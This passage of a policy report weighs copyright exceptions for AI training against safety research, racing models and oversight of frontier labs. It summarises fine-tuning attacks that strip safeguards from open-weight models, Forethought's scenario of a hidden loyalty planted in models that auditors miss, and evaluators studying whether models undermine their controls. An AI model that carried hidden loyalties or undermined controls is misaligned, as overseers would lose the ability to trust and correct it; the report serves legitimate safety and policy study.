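These terms came out of conversations with authors and publishers, who complained that commercial developers were exploiting their work. The exception itself might not require them on Paul Keller's reading, but on Eleonora Rosati's stricter reading, the ban on commercial use looks like a sensible precaution. Either way, a start-up that wants to sell a research assistant to historians can't build it on SHARE, but could build it on Apertus.

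Publishers also worried that a model trained only on good academic writing would be ideal for students who wanted to cheat, so the researchers built an interface that generates no text. A user pastes in a draft, and the program highlights words that SHARE would not have predicted. These can be typing errors or signs of new ideas.

SHARE also shows that a European project can easily end up copying works outside Europe. The researchers prepared the raw texts on EU servers but did some of the training on rented servers in the United States. They sent the texts there as tokens, which they deleted 30 days after training ended. Software can turn tokens back into text, so the tokens were probably still copies of the papers, and American law would govern them.

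The project depended on outside support for computing. Nvidia donated time on eight chips, and a Dutch public grant paid for time on 20 more. By April 2026, the larger model had completed only 15% of its planned training. The two SHARE models together had used about 11,000 chip-hours, less than a thousandth of the upper figure for Apertus.

Even so, SHARE did well in its own field. Gonçalves and colleagues took 275 recent abstracts and asked each model to choose between words such as "positive" and "negative" where the right choice depended on knowing the subject. SHARE got 77.1% right and Phi-4 got 81.8%, a difference of 13 questions. Phi-4 had trained on about 100 times as many tokens. Adjusting for how often each answer was correct narrowed the gap to about two percentage points. The test is small and SHARE's developers wrote it, and Phi-4 was better at predicting the wording of academic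 abstracts. But the result suggests that a university with the right papers can build a useful specialist model for very little money.

### Training without restricted text

A research exception matters less if developers can do without the works it covers. To test whether they can, Kandpal and colleagues assembled the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is either out of copyright or licensed for anyone to use for any purpose. The text comes from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, computer code, and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. The researchers excluded text written by language models and works whose licences forbid commercial use.

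They also left out some large collections because of what they call licence laundering, where someone reposts a copyrighted work under an open licence without the right to do so. Some mislabelled works probably got in anyway.

To compare datasets, the researchers trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. The Common Pile model beat those trained on three other openly licensed collections in every test. A model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered set of ordinary web pages, did best on most tests. The Common Pile model was stronger on scientific and academic knowledge but clearly weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because its training data contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

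The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first used 1 trillion tokens. On more than half the tests, it beat models of the same size that were trained on unlicensed text with the same amount of computing, such as Meta's first Llama. The second used 2 trillion tokens and was competitive with Llama 2.

Those rivals date from 2023 and early 2024. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of about the same size from 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and did better than Comma on most tests. The Common Pile doesn't have nearly enough text for that. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Training on 36 trillion with the same mixture would mean repeating those sources nearly 300 times, and models gain less from each additional repetition. Openly licensed text can therefore produce a small model that is decent by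 the standards of a few years ago, but a developer aiming for the frontier would not have enough of it.

Leaving out only the websites that block AI crawlers removes much less text. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, started with a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8%. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from the full collection and another on 100 billion tokens from the reduced one. They also trained a third model without any pages from 1,158 news publishers.

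Averaged over ten general tests, the model trained on everything scored 42.5%, the one trained without blocked material scored 42.8%, and the one trained without news scored 42.6%. The second model came out slightly ahead only because it did five points better on one test. Without that test, it would have been 0.3 points behind. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

This is encouraging for developers who respect opt-outs, but the models were too weak for some of these tests to be informative. All three scored about 20% on a five-option test of common sense, which is what guessing would achieve, so that test can't show which model had the better training data.

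The results for medicine were different. Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without pages from medical sites that block crawlers. Adding those pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on questions about health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a version with far less training, adding the pages didn't improve the first score and barely improved the second. Restricted text may therefore become more valuable as models improve, though two tests are limited evidence. Fan and colleagues say the effect on larger models is still an open question.

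They also found that blocking crawlers doesn't keep an article out of the data. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with something on the *New York Times* website. After they removed the sites that block crawlers, 0.267% still did, mostly because other sites had republished the articles. So opt-outs affect developers so little partly because they don't work very well.

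Fan and colleagues, who work at the two universities behind Apertus, recommend that developers respect the blocks. The advice seems reasonable for a general-purpose model at that scale. A hospital research group has more reason to want the exception, which would let it use the medical sites too.

### Safety research that needs the training data

Outside researchers can do a lot of safety work without seeing any training data. If a model's weights are public, they can examine its internal workings, try to get past its safeguards, or fine-tune it to see what changes. To answer other questions, they need to know what the model was trained on, and for some they need to train a new model.

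Research on memorisation, for example, depends on access to training data. When a model produces a paragraph of somebody's medical history, a researcher needs that data to find out whether the model memorised it or made it up. Researchers can also use the data to compare memorisation of texts that appeared once with that of texts that appeared a hundred times. Fan and colleagues gave their models the openings of 12,800 *New York Times* articles and compared what the models wrote next with the originals. The longest matching passage was about 8% shorter in the model whose training data respected crawler blocks. That model also answered slightly fewer factual questions about the articles correctly (27.5% instead of 28.9%).

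Gonçalves and colleagues ran a similar check on SHARE, prompting it with excerpts from its training texts, and it reproduced only disclaimers and standard headings. This suggests the weights contain little protected text, which is reassuring for a university that wants to release a model. But the researchers give no overall rate of reproduction, and someone trying harder might extract more. The Apertus team tried to prevent memorisation during training by leaving some tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, which makes it harder for the model to learn passages word for word.

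Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data is harder. Suppose a model keeps recommending a dangerous dose of a drug, and researchers suspect one medical forum. The most direct test is to train the model again without the forum and see whether the advice changes. Testing each source this way in a dataset with 30 sources, like the Common Pile, would take 30 more training runs.

Even that could miss the cause if two forums contain the same bad advice, since removing only one would change nothing. A more thorough method, borrowed from game theory, measures each source's effect in every possible combination with the others. With n sources there are 2ⁿ combinations, so 30 sources would require training more than a billion models. Researchers therefore usually estimate a document's influence from the finished model, which takes far less computation but, as Fan and colleagues warn, can be inaccurate.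 All these methods require access to the training documents.

A research exception helps with only part of this, because it doesn't let a university publish the documents for others to check. Kandpal and colleagues can share the whole Common Pile because its documents are openly licensed. An earlier dataset, the Pile, included unlicensed text and drew copyright takedown requests. For studies that other people need to repeat, a smaller dataset that anyone may share can be more useful than a larger one that must stay on one university's servers.

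### The "Deep Ignorance" experiments

Developers usually make a model safer after pretraining, by fine-tuning it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone can remove that safeguard from an open-weight model by fine-tuning it again, often in a few hundred steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model that never learned dangerous material is harder to misuse. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group.

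The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web. They trained one on the unfiltered data. For the others, they first removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon.

The filter worked in two stages. First, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical words, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents were not flagged and needed no further review. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then classified the rest by whether they were about dangerous topics. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

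The researchers also tried a cruder version that removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8% of the main dataset. This also removed a lot of harmless biology text.

To measure the result, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest answer would get 46% of these questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

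The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall noticeably. For comparison, the team used circuit breaking on the unfiltered model. This leading method, applied after training, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. It did slightly better than filtering on the ordinary multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder ones.

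The larger difference appeared when the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning each one for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with existing safeguards. Circuit breaking, unlike filtering, soon failed even when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles. A company might therefore disable circuit breaking by accident while adapting a model for its own use.

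Each attack took only 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't very many for a determined attacker. They think the text would be harder to obtain than the computing. The fairly harmless biology text they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and collecting dangerous text might take much more expertise.

Filtering has a serious weakness, however. A filtered model given a scientific abstract containing the answer can use it about as well as an unfiltered model. A model that can search the web could therefore look up much of what it never learned. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model to find it. The model might still help them understand it.

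The team also trained models on versions of the biology documents rewritten to contain false information, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information would be to fill in. The method worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often increased the filtered models' knowledge.

Filtering also may not work for every kind of harm. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts, such as how to modify a virus, come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. Filtering may not prevent rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, because these tendencies don't depend on precise facts.

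That distinction also applies to SHARE. Gonçalves and colleagues report that the model was trained on no material about biological weapons or cybersecurity, and that when they asked an early chat version how to increase crime in Rotterdam, it suggested ways to reduce it. Leaving out dangerous material is a plausible safeguard, but the Rotterdam answer is a single example, and selecting good academic papers can't be relied on to give a model good values.

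The filtering experiments could not have used someone else's finished model, because its weights would already contain the knowledge. The researchers needed the whole training set, the freedom to change it, and enough computing power to train several versions. They published their models and training data but withheld the dataset of filtered text.

### What exceptions can't supply

A copyright exception doesn't give researchers the right to see a company's model or its training data. Anthropic and OpenAI decide which outsiders may examine their weights. When O'Brien and colleagues were writing in 2025, several frontier developers had mentioned filtering dangerous material from their training data, but none had published precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they tested the result, so outsiders couldn't check whether the filtering worked.

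Research institutions can test data filtering on their own models, but only small ones. "Deep Ignorance" stopped training its models once they got half the biology questions right, to save computing for the filtering experiments. It never trained them to follow instructions, and they were weaker than other open models of their size. Training one model at the scale of Apertus would take roughly 300 times as much computing, and comparing filtered and unfiltered versions requires at least two. Training two could take about a year on the hardware that trained Apertus.

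A larger, more capable model might also work out some of the missing biology from the harmless biology that the filter left in, which a model of 6.9 billion parameters couldn't do. Filtering was also weakest when a model could search the web, as frontier models routinely do. To find out how filtering affects a much larger model, a university would need the chips to train one, which a copyright exception for data wouldn't provide.

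Companies often supply the chips. Nvidia donated chips to SHARE, and the cloud company CoreWeave donated chips that EleutherAI used to develop its filters. SHARE says that its funders had no influence on the work, and there is no sign that CoreWeave influenced EleutherAI's work. But a university that wants to test something embarrassing to the AI industry may find such donations harder to get, and a copyright exception would not provide the chips.

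European researchers who run publicly funded projects told the European Commission in a letter, which Open Future quotes, that legal clarity on training is "as essential as compute power or funding". The law has clearly affected what data projects like GPT-NL and SHARE use and who may use the resulting models, but it has had much less effect on the projects' size. SHARE had the legal right to train on all the papers it had collected, but by April 2026 it had completed 15% of its planned training.

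## Whether more frontier developers make AI safer

A research exception alone is unlikely to bring a new developer to the frontier. A few more organisations might reach it if a government combined the exception with a large grant of computing power, or opened the exception to companies. Some people who worry about AI would see that as a setback, because they expect developers to race more recklessly when there are more of them. Others are more worried about one or two companies controlling the technology.

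### Racing to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple mathematical model to argue that extra developers are dangerous. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be any number between zero and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. If the winner chose s = 0.8, its AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

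A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster, but only if that team wins. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

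se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, adding teams lowers safety. A team with four rivals is less likely to win than a team with one, so it has less reason to worry about the harm its carelessness would do, but it gains just as much from cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the outcomes when teams know only their own capability and when they know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with e set to 0.5. A higher μ means skill matters more relative to risk-taking.

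| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Going from two teams to five usually raises the chance of disaster, but it lowers the chance when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Under those conditions, strong teams can take precautions and still have a good chance of winning. Only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

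In the model, when every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second-place team. A newcomer therefore makes no difference unless it gets into the top two, and the developers most likely to benefit from a copyright exception are well behind. Every new team in the model also has the same chance of being the best, which is unrealistic for a public institute with GPT-NL's budget of €13.5 million.

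A newer model has labs choose how fast to go. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total danger by at least

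Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly loss from waiting, κ is how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term grows with N because, in Gan's main version, each lab accounts for only 1/N of the danger, so slowing down alone achieves less. The second term grows because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. If the labs had to choose one pace together, they would accept a delay at 0.25%.

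In Gan's model, two racing labs devote 11% of their computing to capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With three labs, the figures are 50% and 75%. With four, they are 95%, the most the model allows, and 81%. These figures aren't forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and fitted the model so that three labs would devote 50%. The direction of the result is therefore more informative than its size. Even the direction is less certain if each new lab adds its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total. Labs may then slow down as their number grows, though the total risk still rose in Gan's calculations, which went up to five labs.

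Gan also finds that labs would stop racing if they all published their discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Research institutions like to publish, but the leading companies would have to publish immediately too. If Apertus's developers publish everything and OpenAI doesn't, OpenAI just gains access to their discoveries.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid better. They often chose the unsafe option even when the risk to themselves could reach 90%, and falling behind encouraged this. A new developer usually starts behind, so it might be more reckless than the leaders, though its mistakes should do less damage while its models are weaker. A laboratory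 game is also only a rough guide to what a company with lawyers and customers would do.

A research exception is too weak to start such a race, since it doesn't bring any developer close to second place. An exception open to companies could intensify competition among developers like Mistral and Z.ai, for whom data would be a large expense. This would put pressure on the leaders only if the followers got close enough to threaten them.

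### Power in a few hands

Taken alone, the race models suggest that a single developer would be safer, since it would have nobody to race. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how such a developer's leaders might seize power using AI that surpassed human experts at hacking, military planning and designing weapons.

Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. Forethought worries that AI could do their jobs and obey one person. The head of an AI company might replace its researchers with AI systems, then order those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. If the army later bought robots that ran on those models, the company's head could command the robots. Outside auditors might miss the hidden loyalty because their own AI was too weak.

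Several developers with similar abilities could keep one another in check. One company might use its models to find what another had hidden, and an army could buy from more than one supplier, as Forethought recommends. Forethought considers the danger significantly higher with only one frontier developer, but expects the number of developers to shrink as costs rise. AI that speeds up its own development could also give one company a long lead, and a government might merge rival projects for security.

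The argument concerns AI far more capable than anything available when Forethought published it in April 2025. It rests on reasoning about incentives, since no such coup has happened. Having more developers also doesn't solve the problem inside each company, where a chief executive might still have sole access to the best models. It may even increase the number of people able to attempt a coup. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model will spread to rivals and eventually to open-weight models. A small group could then cause serious disruption without controlling a leading company.

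A developer can act as a check on the leading developer only if it is almost as capable. Forethought warns that even a few months could be an enormous gap once AI accelerates its own progress, and the research institutions that have built models so far are much further behind than that. A research exception might still help by training people who audit AI companies, but it wouldn't create a rival able to restrain those companies.

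Free data could also make the concentration worse. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that when anyone can copy information for free, most of its value goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it. They want journalists, researchers and artists to negotiate with AI companies as a group. They also doubt that open models will spread power if the best closed models stay ahead, or if only people with capital can profit from open ones.

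Their reasoning is plausible, though they don't measure the effect. It applies mainly to exceptions that cover companies, because a research exception gives Google free data only when researchers publish a dataset or a model. Under collective bargaining, newcomers would also have to pay for data. It might take some money and influence from the largest AI companies without adding any competitors.

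### Flaws that many products share

A more ordinary danger of relying on a few models is that a thousand companies' products may all make the same mistakes because they are built on the same model. An AI medical assistant and an insurer's claims system could both misread the same drug name, and a trick that gets past the safeguards in one might work in the other.

If flaws in different models are independent, having more models leads to more incidents but makes it much less likely that all the models fail at once. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If everyone uses one model, there's a 5% chance that a flaw affects everybody. With four equally popular models, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to about 19%, but the chance that all four are flawed is less than one in 100,000.

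However, real models are not independent. Many developers train on the same web pages, and some train on answers from a competitor's model, so their models can copy its errors. A start-up that fine-tunes Llama has not created an independent alternative to Llama.

Copyright exceptions have a better chance of helping here, because a smaller, non-frontier model is a good enough alternative for many jobs. An exception that lets developers use different material, such as a national library's books, might also make their models' mistakes less alike. But a model that only noncommercial users may run, like SHARE, can't replace a faulty one in a hospital's commercial software. The exception would have to cover companies, or research bodies that let companies use their models.

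### Overseeing six companies

A government can bring six companies together to agree on safety measures. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. On 3 December, they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that January date.

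The commitments are voluntary. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Even in this small group, Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but didn't sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Gan adds that the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing each lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, but the labs give up some of the extra safety to go faster.

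Officials can act quickly when they deal with only a few companies. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market until the company had improved their security. That would have been too late if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights.

One drawback of this closeness is that rules officials work out with the largest developers may suit those developers. The government also kept its framework for reviewing new models private, and a newcomer can't easily comply with rules it hasn't seen. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy too.

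It is also easier to provide skilled evaluators for a few companies than for many. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can remove certain information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

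OpenAI has agreements with METR and three other organisations (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*), but the access is limited. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Another group will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

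Evaluators who work inside a company should learn more than outsiders do, but they may find it harder to stay independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has. Those are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. Still, METR can publish embarrassing findings, which has some value even if it can't stop a model's release.

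This kind of oversight would be hard to extend to many developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can). Six evaluators for each would require 432 people with rare skills. Most of those programmes presumably didn't need that much attention. But even for the leading companies, there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see and no settled way to fund their work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

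Capable open-weight models from abroad take away much of the advantage of having few frontier developers. The six American companies' promises don't bind Z.ai, which was only six or seven months behind at cybersecurity tasks in October. The US government can't recall a model that people have downloaded from China, and it can't put an evaluator in a Chinese company without that company's agreement.

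The remaining advantage is a head start, because the most dangerous abilities will probably appear first at a company that evaluators can visit and that can give defenders time to prepare. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic initially limited Mythos to a small group of partners, including banks and large technology companies, then added 150 organisations in June. A six-month head start is long enough to fix a lot of software, but it won't keep a dangerous ability secret permanently.

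Copyright has little effect on the number of frontier developers. An exception in Britain or the EU wouldn't add enough of them to overwhelm the evaluators. A strict rule wouldn't keep the group small either, because Chinese companies would still release models that British users could download.

### Nonprofit developers and safer conduct

A noncommercial condition might select more careful developers. Gan's model offers some support for this, since its labs race mainly for the commercial prize. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, three labs would spend 0.33% of their computing on capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. These changes require the contest to end for all the labs, however, and a nonprofit that enters a market full of companies does not end the contest among them.

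Nonprofits can also have strong reasons to race. A charity that thinks every other developer is dangerously careless would hate to see a rival win, so it has high enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A company that only wanted a share of the profits might mind coming second less. In the model, with three teams, μ at 1 and nobody's capability known, increasing every team's enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 67%.

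OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes its charter's concern about AI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI later set up a for-profit arm, largely to pay for computing power, and is now one of the leading competitors. Another nonprofit trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs, whatever its intentions.

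Other nonprofits have behaved in very different ways. LAION had to withdraw its dataset after outsiders found links to child abuse images in it, while EleutherAI helped filter dangerous biology out of training data. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of the programmes in the 2020 survey. These few cases can't show whether nonprofits are safer on average, but they show that a developer's legal status is a poor substitute for checking what it does.

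Copyright law doesn't take this into account, and in LAION's case the Hamburg court counted free release as evidence of a noncommercial purpose. A nonprofit that shared a dangerous model only with approved users, as Anthropic did with Mythos, would be more cautious but would lose that evidence.

### Research exemptions in AI safety laws

A research institution that did reach the frontier might also avoid some of the safety rules that apply to companies. The EU's AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

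The Act presumes that a general-purpose model it covers poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply even if the developer releases the weights openly.

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six calculations per parameter per token. The larger Apertus 1.5, with 70 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, therefore took about 7 × 10²⁴ calculations, or 70% of the EU threshold for the presumption. So the largest research model described here falls below that threshold because of its size, whether or not the research exemption applies.

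The exemption would probably cover a university that trained a model ten times larger and used it only in its own laboratory, but the duties would apply if the university put the model on the EU market. It's less clear whether they would apply if it posted the weights under a licence that allows only noncommercial research, because it could argue that the model still serves research alone. But someone who wanted to use the model for a cyberattack would ignore the licence, and the model would be just as dangerous as one from a company.

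A company that then adapted the university's model might not take on the full duties either. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less. A regulator could still argue that the university or the company had put the original on the market, so it isn't certain that this gap exists.

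New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Act exempts accredited colleges and universities insofar as they do academic research.

The revenue threshold already excludes most nonprofit research institutes, but it wouldn't exclude a large university. Columbia, for example, takes in several billion dollars a year from tuition, medical care and research grants. The academic exemption therefore matters for the universities that might be able to afford a very large model, though none is close to needing it. Reaching 10²⁶ calculations would take about 14 times as much computing as the larger Apertus 1.5 model, or roughly seven years on the same hardware.

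A copyright exception alone won't put a university past these thresholds, but an exception combined with government-supplied chips might. If the government told the university to use the model only for research, the university would have a stronger claim to both the EU's copyright exception and the AI Act's research exemption. The most powerful public model in Europe could then have fewer legal safety duties than a weaker commercial model.

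## Other ways to draw the line, and whom each would admit

A noncommercial condition separates developers by whether they plan to sell something, which is a poor indicator of how large or how careful they are. Legislators could instead draw the line by the developer's size, the kind of research, or whether the right holder objects. They could also let everyone copy but require those who profit to pay. Britain has considered several of these ideas and has so far kept its existing rule.

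### The four British options

From December 2024 to February 2025, the UK government consulted on four options for copyright and AI. At the time it preferred an exception open to companies, with an opt-out for right holders. In March 2026 it dropped that preference without choosing another.

| Option | Share of responses | Government's position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the law as it is | 10% | Stays in force for now |
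| Require a licence in every case | 81% | No change to existing exceptions or to the law on models trained abroad |
| Exception for any data mining, with no opt-out | Lowest of the four | Won't pursue it at this time |
| Exception for any data mining, with an opt-out | 3% | No longer preferred |

An earlier government update put support for compulsory licensing at 88% because it counted only preferences submitted through an online form. The 81% figure also includes emailed responses. Neither figure measures public opinion, because most of the 11,520 responses reflected the views of right holders and the creative industries, and many repeated template letters.

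The two most popular options are also more alike than their names suggest. Many people who chose compulsory licensing were content with British copyright law as it stood but wanted it better enforced, mainly by making developers disclose what they train on.

Creators criticized the opt-out exception because they thought opting out would be impractical, especially for individuals with thousands of works online. Several developers of foundation models also criticized it, fearing that opting out would become so easy that the exception would leave them too little to train on.

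### Exceptions that companies can use

A broad exception would admit every developer that can pay for chips and staff. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, told the government that the other options would entrench the advantage of the "tech giants". Anthropic said a broad exception would "improve AI safety, reduce bias, and foster robust competition". The claim about competition is plausible for British firms that fine-tune models, since they are the least able to train abroad. The claim about safety is weaker, because the exception would let all developers build their own training sets, not just a commercial safety laboratory in London, and would impose no new safety duty on any of them.

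Copying would be free under this exception, but access might become more expensive. The UK government expects right holders to respond by putting more work behind paywalls and blocking more crawlers. A company like Google could pay for access or use what it already has, while a start-up would find less on the open web. Developers would have little reason to evade such a broad rule, except to use pirated copies or get around a paywall.

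The effect of an opt-out depends on how many copyright owners use it. If most owners of valuable work opt out, developers need almost as many licences as they do now, and the government thinks small firms would find it harder than large ones to make up for the missing works. If few opt out, the rule works much like a broad exception. The government could not predict which would happen. The effect may vary by type of material, since most top news sites have some protection against AI scraping, but crawler blocks removed little of the educational text that Fan and colleagues tested.

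The timing of opt-outs also affects competition. OpenAI worried that if an opt-out could take effect after a developer had collected a work, every new training run would need another legal review. That would be a burden, especially for small firms. But if opt-outs covered only works collected after the opt-out was in place, companies that crawled news sites before publishers began opting out would keep their head start.

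Some crawler operators evade opt-outs by hiding their identity. A publisher that blocks a company's named crawler may still get visits from an unlabelled one, and is unlikely to find out without some disclosure of training data.

### A licence for every work

Compulsory licensing would admit developers that can afford licences in Britain, along with those that train elsewhere. The largest companies would have to do little more than they already do. The Publishers Association cited a report that AI developers spend only 0.1% of their budgets on licences. A tenfold increase would bring that to 1%, although this is an average and a start-up might have to spend a larger share.

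Small sellers have had mixed results under current law. The Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it, but the Association of Independent Music reported that very few smaller AI developers had approached independent record labels. Small developers may not have needed music, or may have used it without asking. Either way, there is no sign yet of a busy market between small buyers and small sellers.

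Developers can avoid compulsory licensing most easily by training in another country. Some right holders therefore want any model sold in Britain to comply with British copyright law, wherever it was trained. In March 2026 the UK government decided not to make this change for now, partly because developers might withdraw their models and leave British start-ups with none to build on. Without the change, compulsory licensing has the least effect on foreign frontier developers, the group its supporters most want to charge.

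### Research exceptions open to companies

Among people who proposed an alternative, the most popular was a narrower exception for particular uses. The UK government describes one version that would permit mining only for science and research, possibly limited further to building or using analytical tools. Another version would cover uses in the public interest, such as software that has to analyse harmful online content to detect it.

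Such an exception could admit a biotechnology company that wants to search published papers for drug targets, even if it hopes to sell the drug. Section 29A probably excludes that company today. The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance would keep section 29A open to everyone but broaden the research purpose it covers to include partnerships with companies, peer review and checking results. That would also help the linguist in Leeds who can't send a corpus to a colleague in Glasgow.

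Publishers would bear some of the cost. British academic publishers received £335 million from commercial text and data mining licences in 2021, according to the Publishers Association. Most of the deals with AI companies came later, and much of the 2021 income may have come from commercial research organisations, which would no longer have to pay for these licences under the new exception. They would still have to pay for subscriptions, so publishers might recover some of the money by raising subscription prices.

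The exception would barely help frontier developers. The government says an exception limited to research could not cover training general-purpose models, and it expects that training to stay in the United States.

It would also be hard to enforce, because a language model can search scientific papers and write a novel with the same weights. The line is clear only for more specialized programs, such as one that predicts the shape of proteins (analytical) or one that writes songs (not analytical). SHARE's interface avoids the problem by generating no text, but a company could add a chat window to the same model in a day.

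Another proposal is to let companies copy works for research but make them pay when they sell something. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, suggested requiring licences and transparency at market entry. RELX, which publishes journals, wanted guidance stating that anyone who commercialises a model trained under the British exception must first license the works.

This would let a spin-out start work without a large data budget, but it might leave the company in a weak bargaining position later. Suppose it trains on 200,000 articles from 40 publishers and then finds a customer. If 39 publishers agree to a price and one refuses, the spin-out has to retrain the model without that publisher's articles or keep it out of commercial use. Each publisher knows this and can hold out for more money. An investor would probably want to know the price before training began.

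### Relief for small developers

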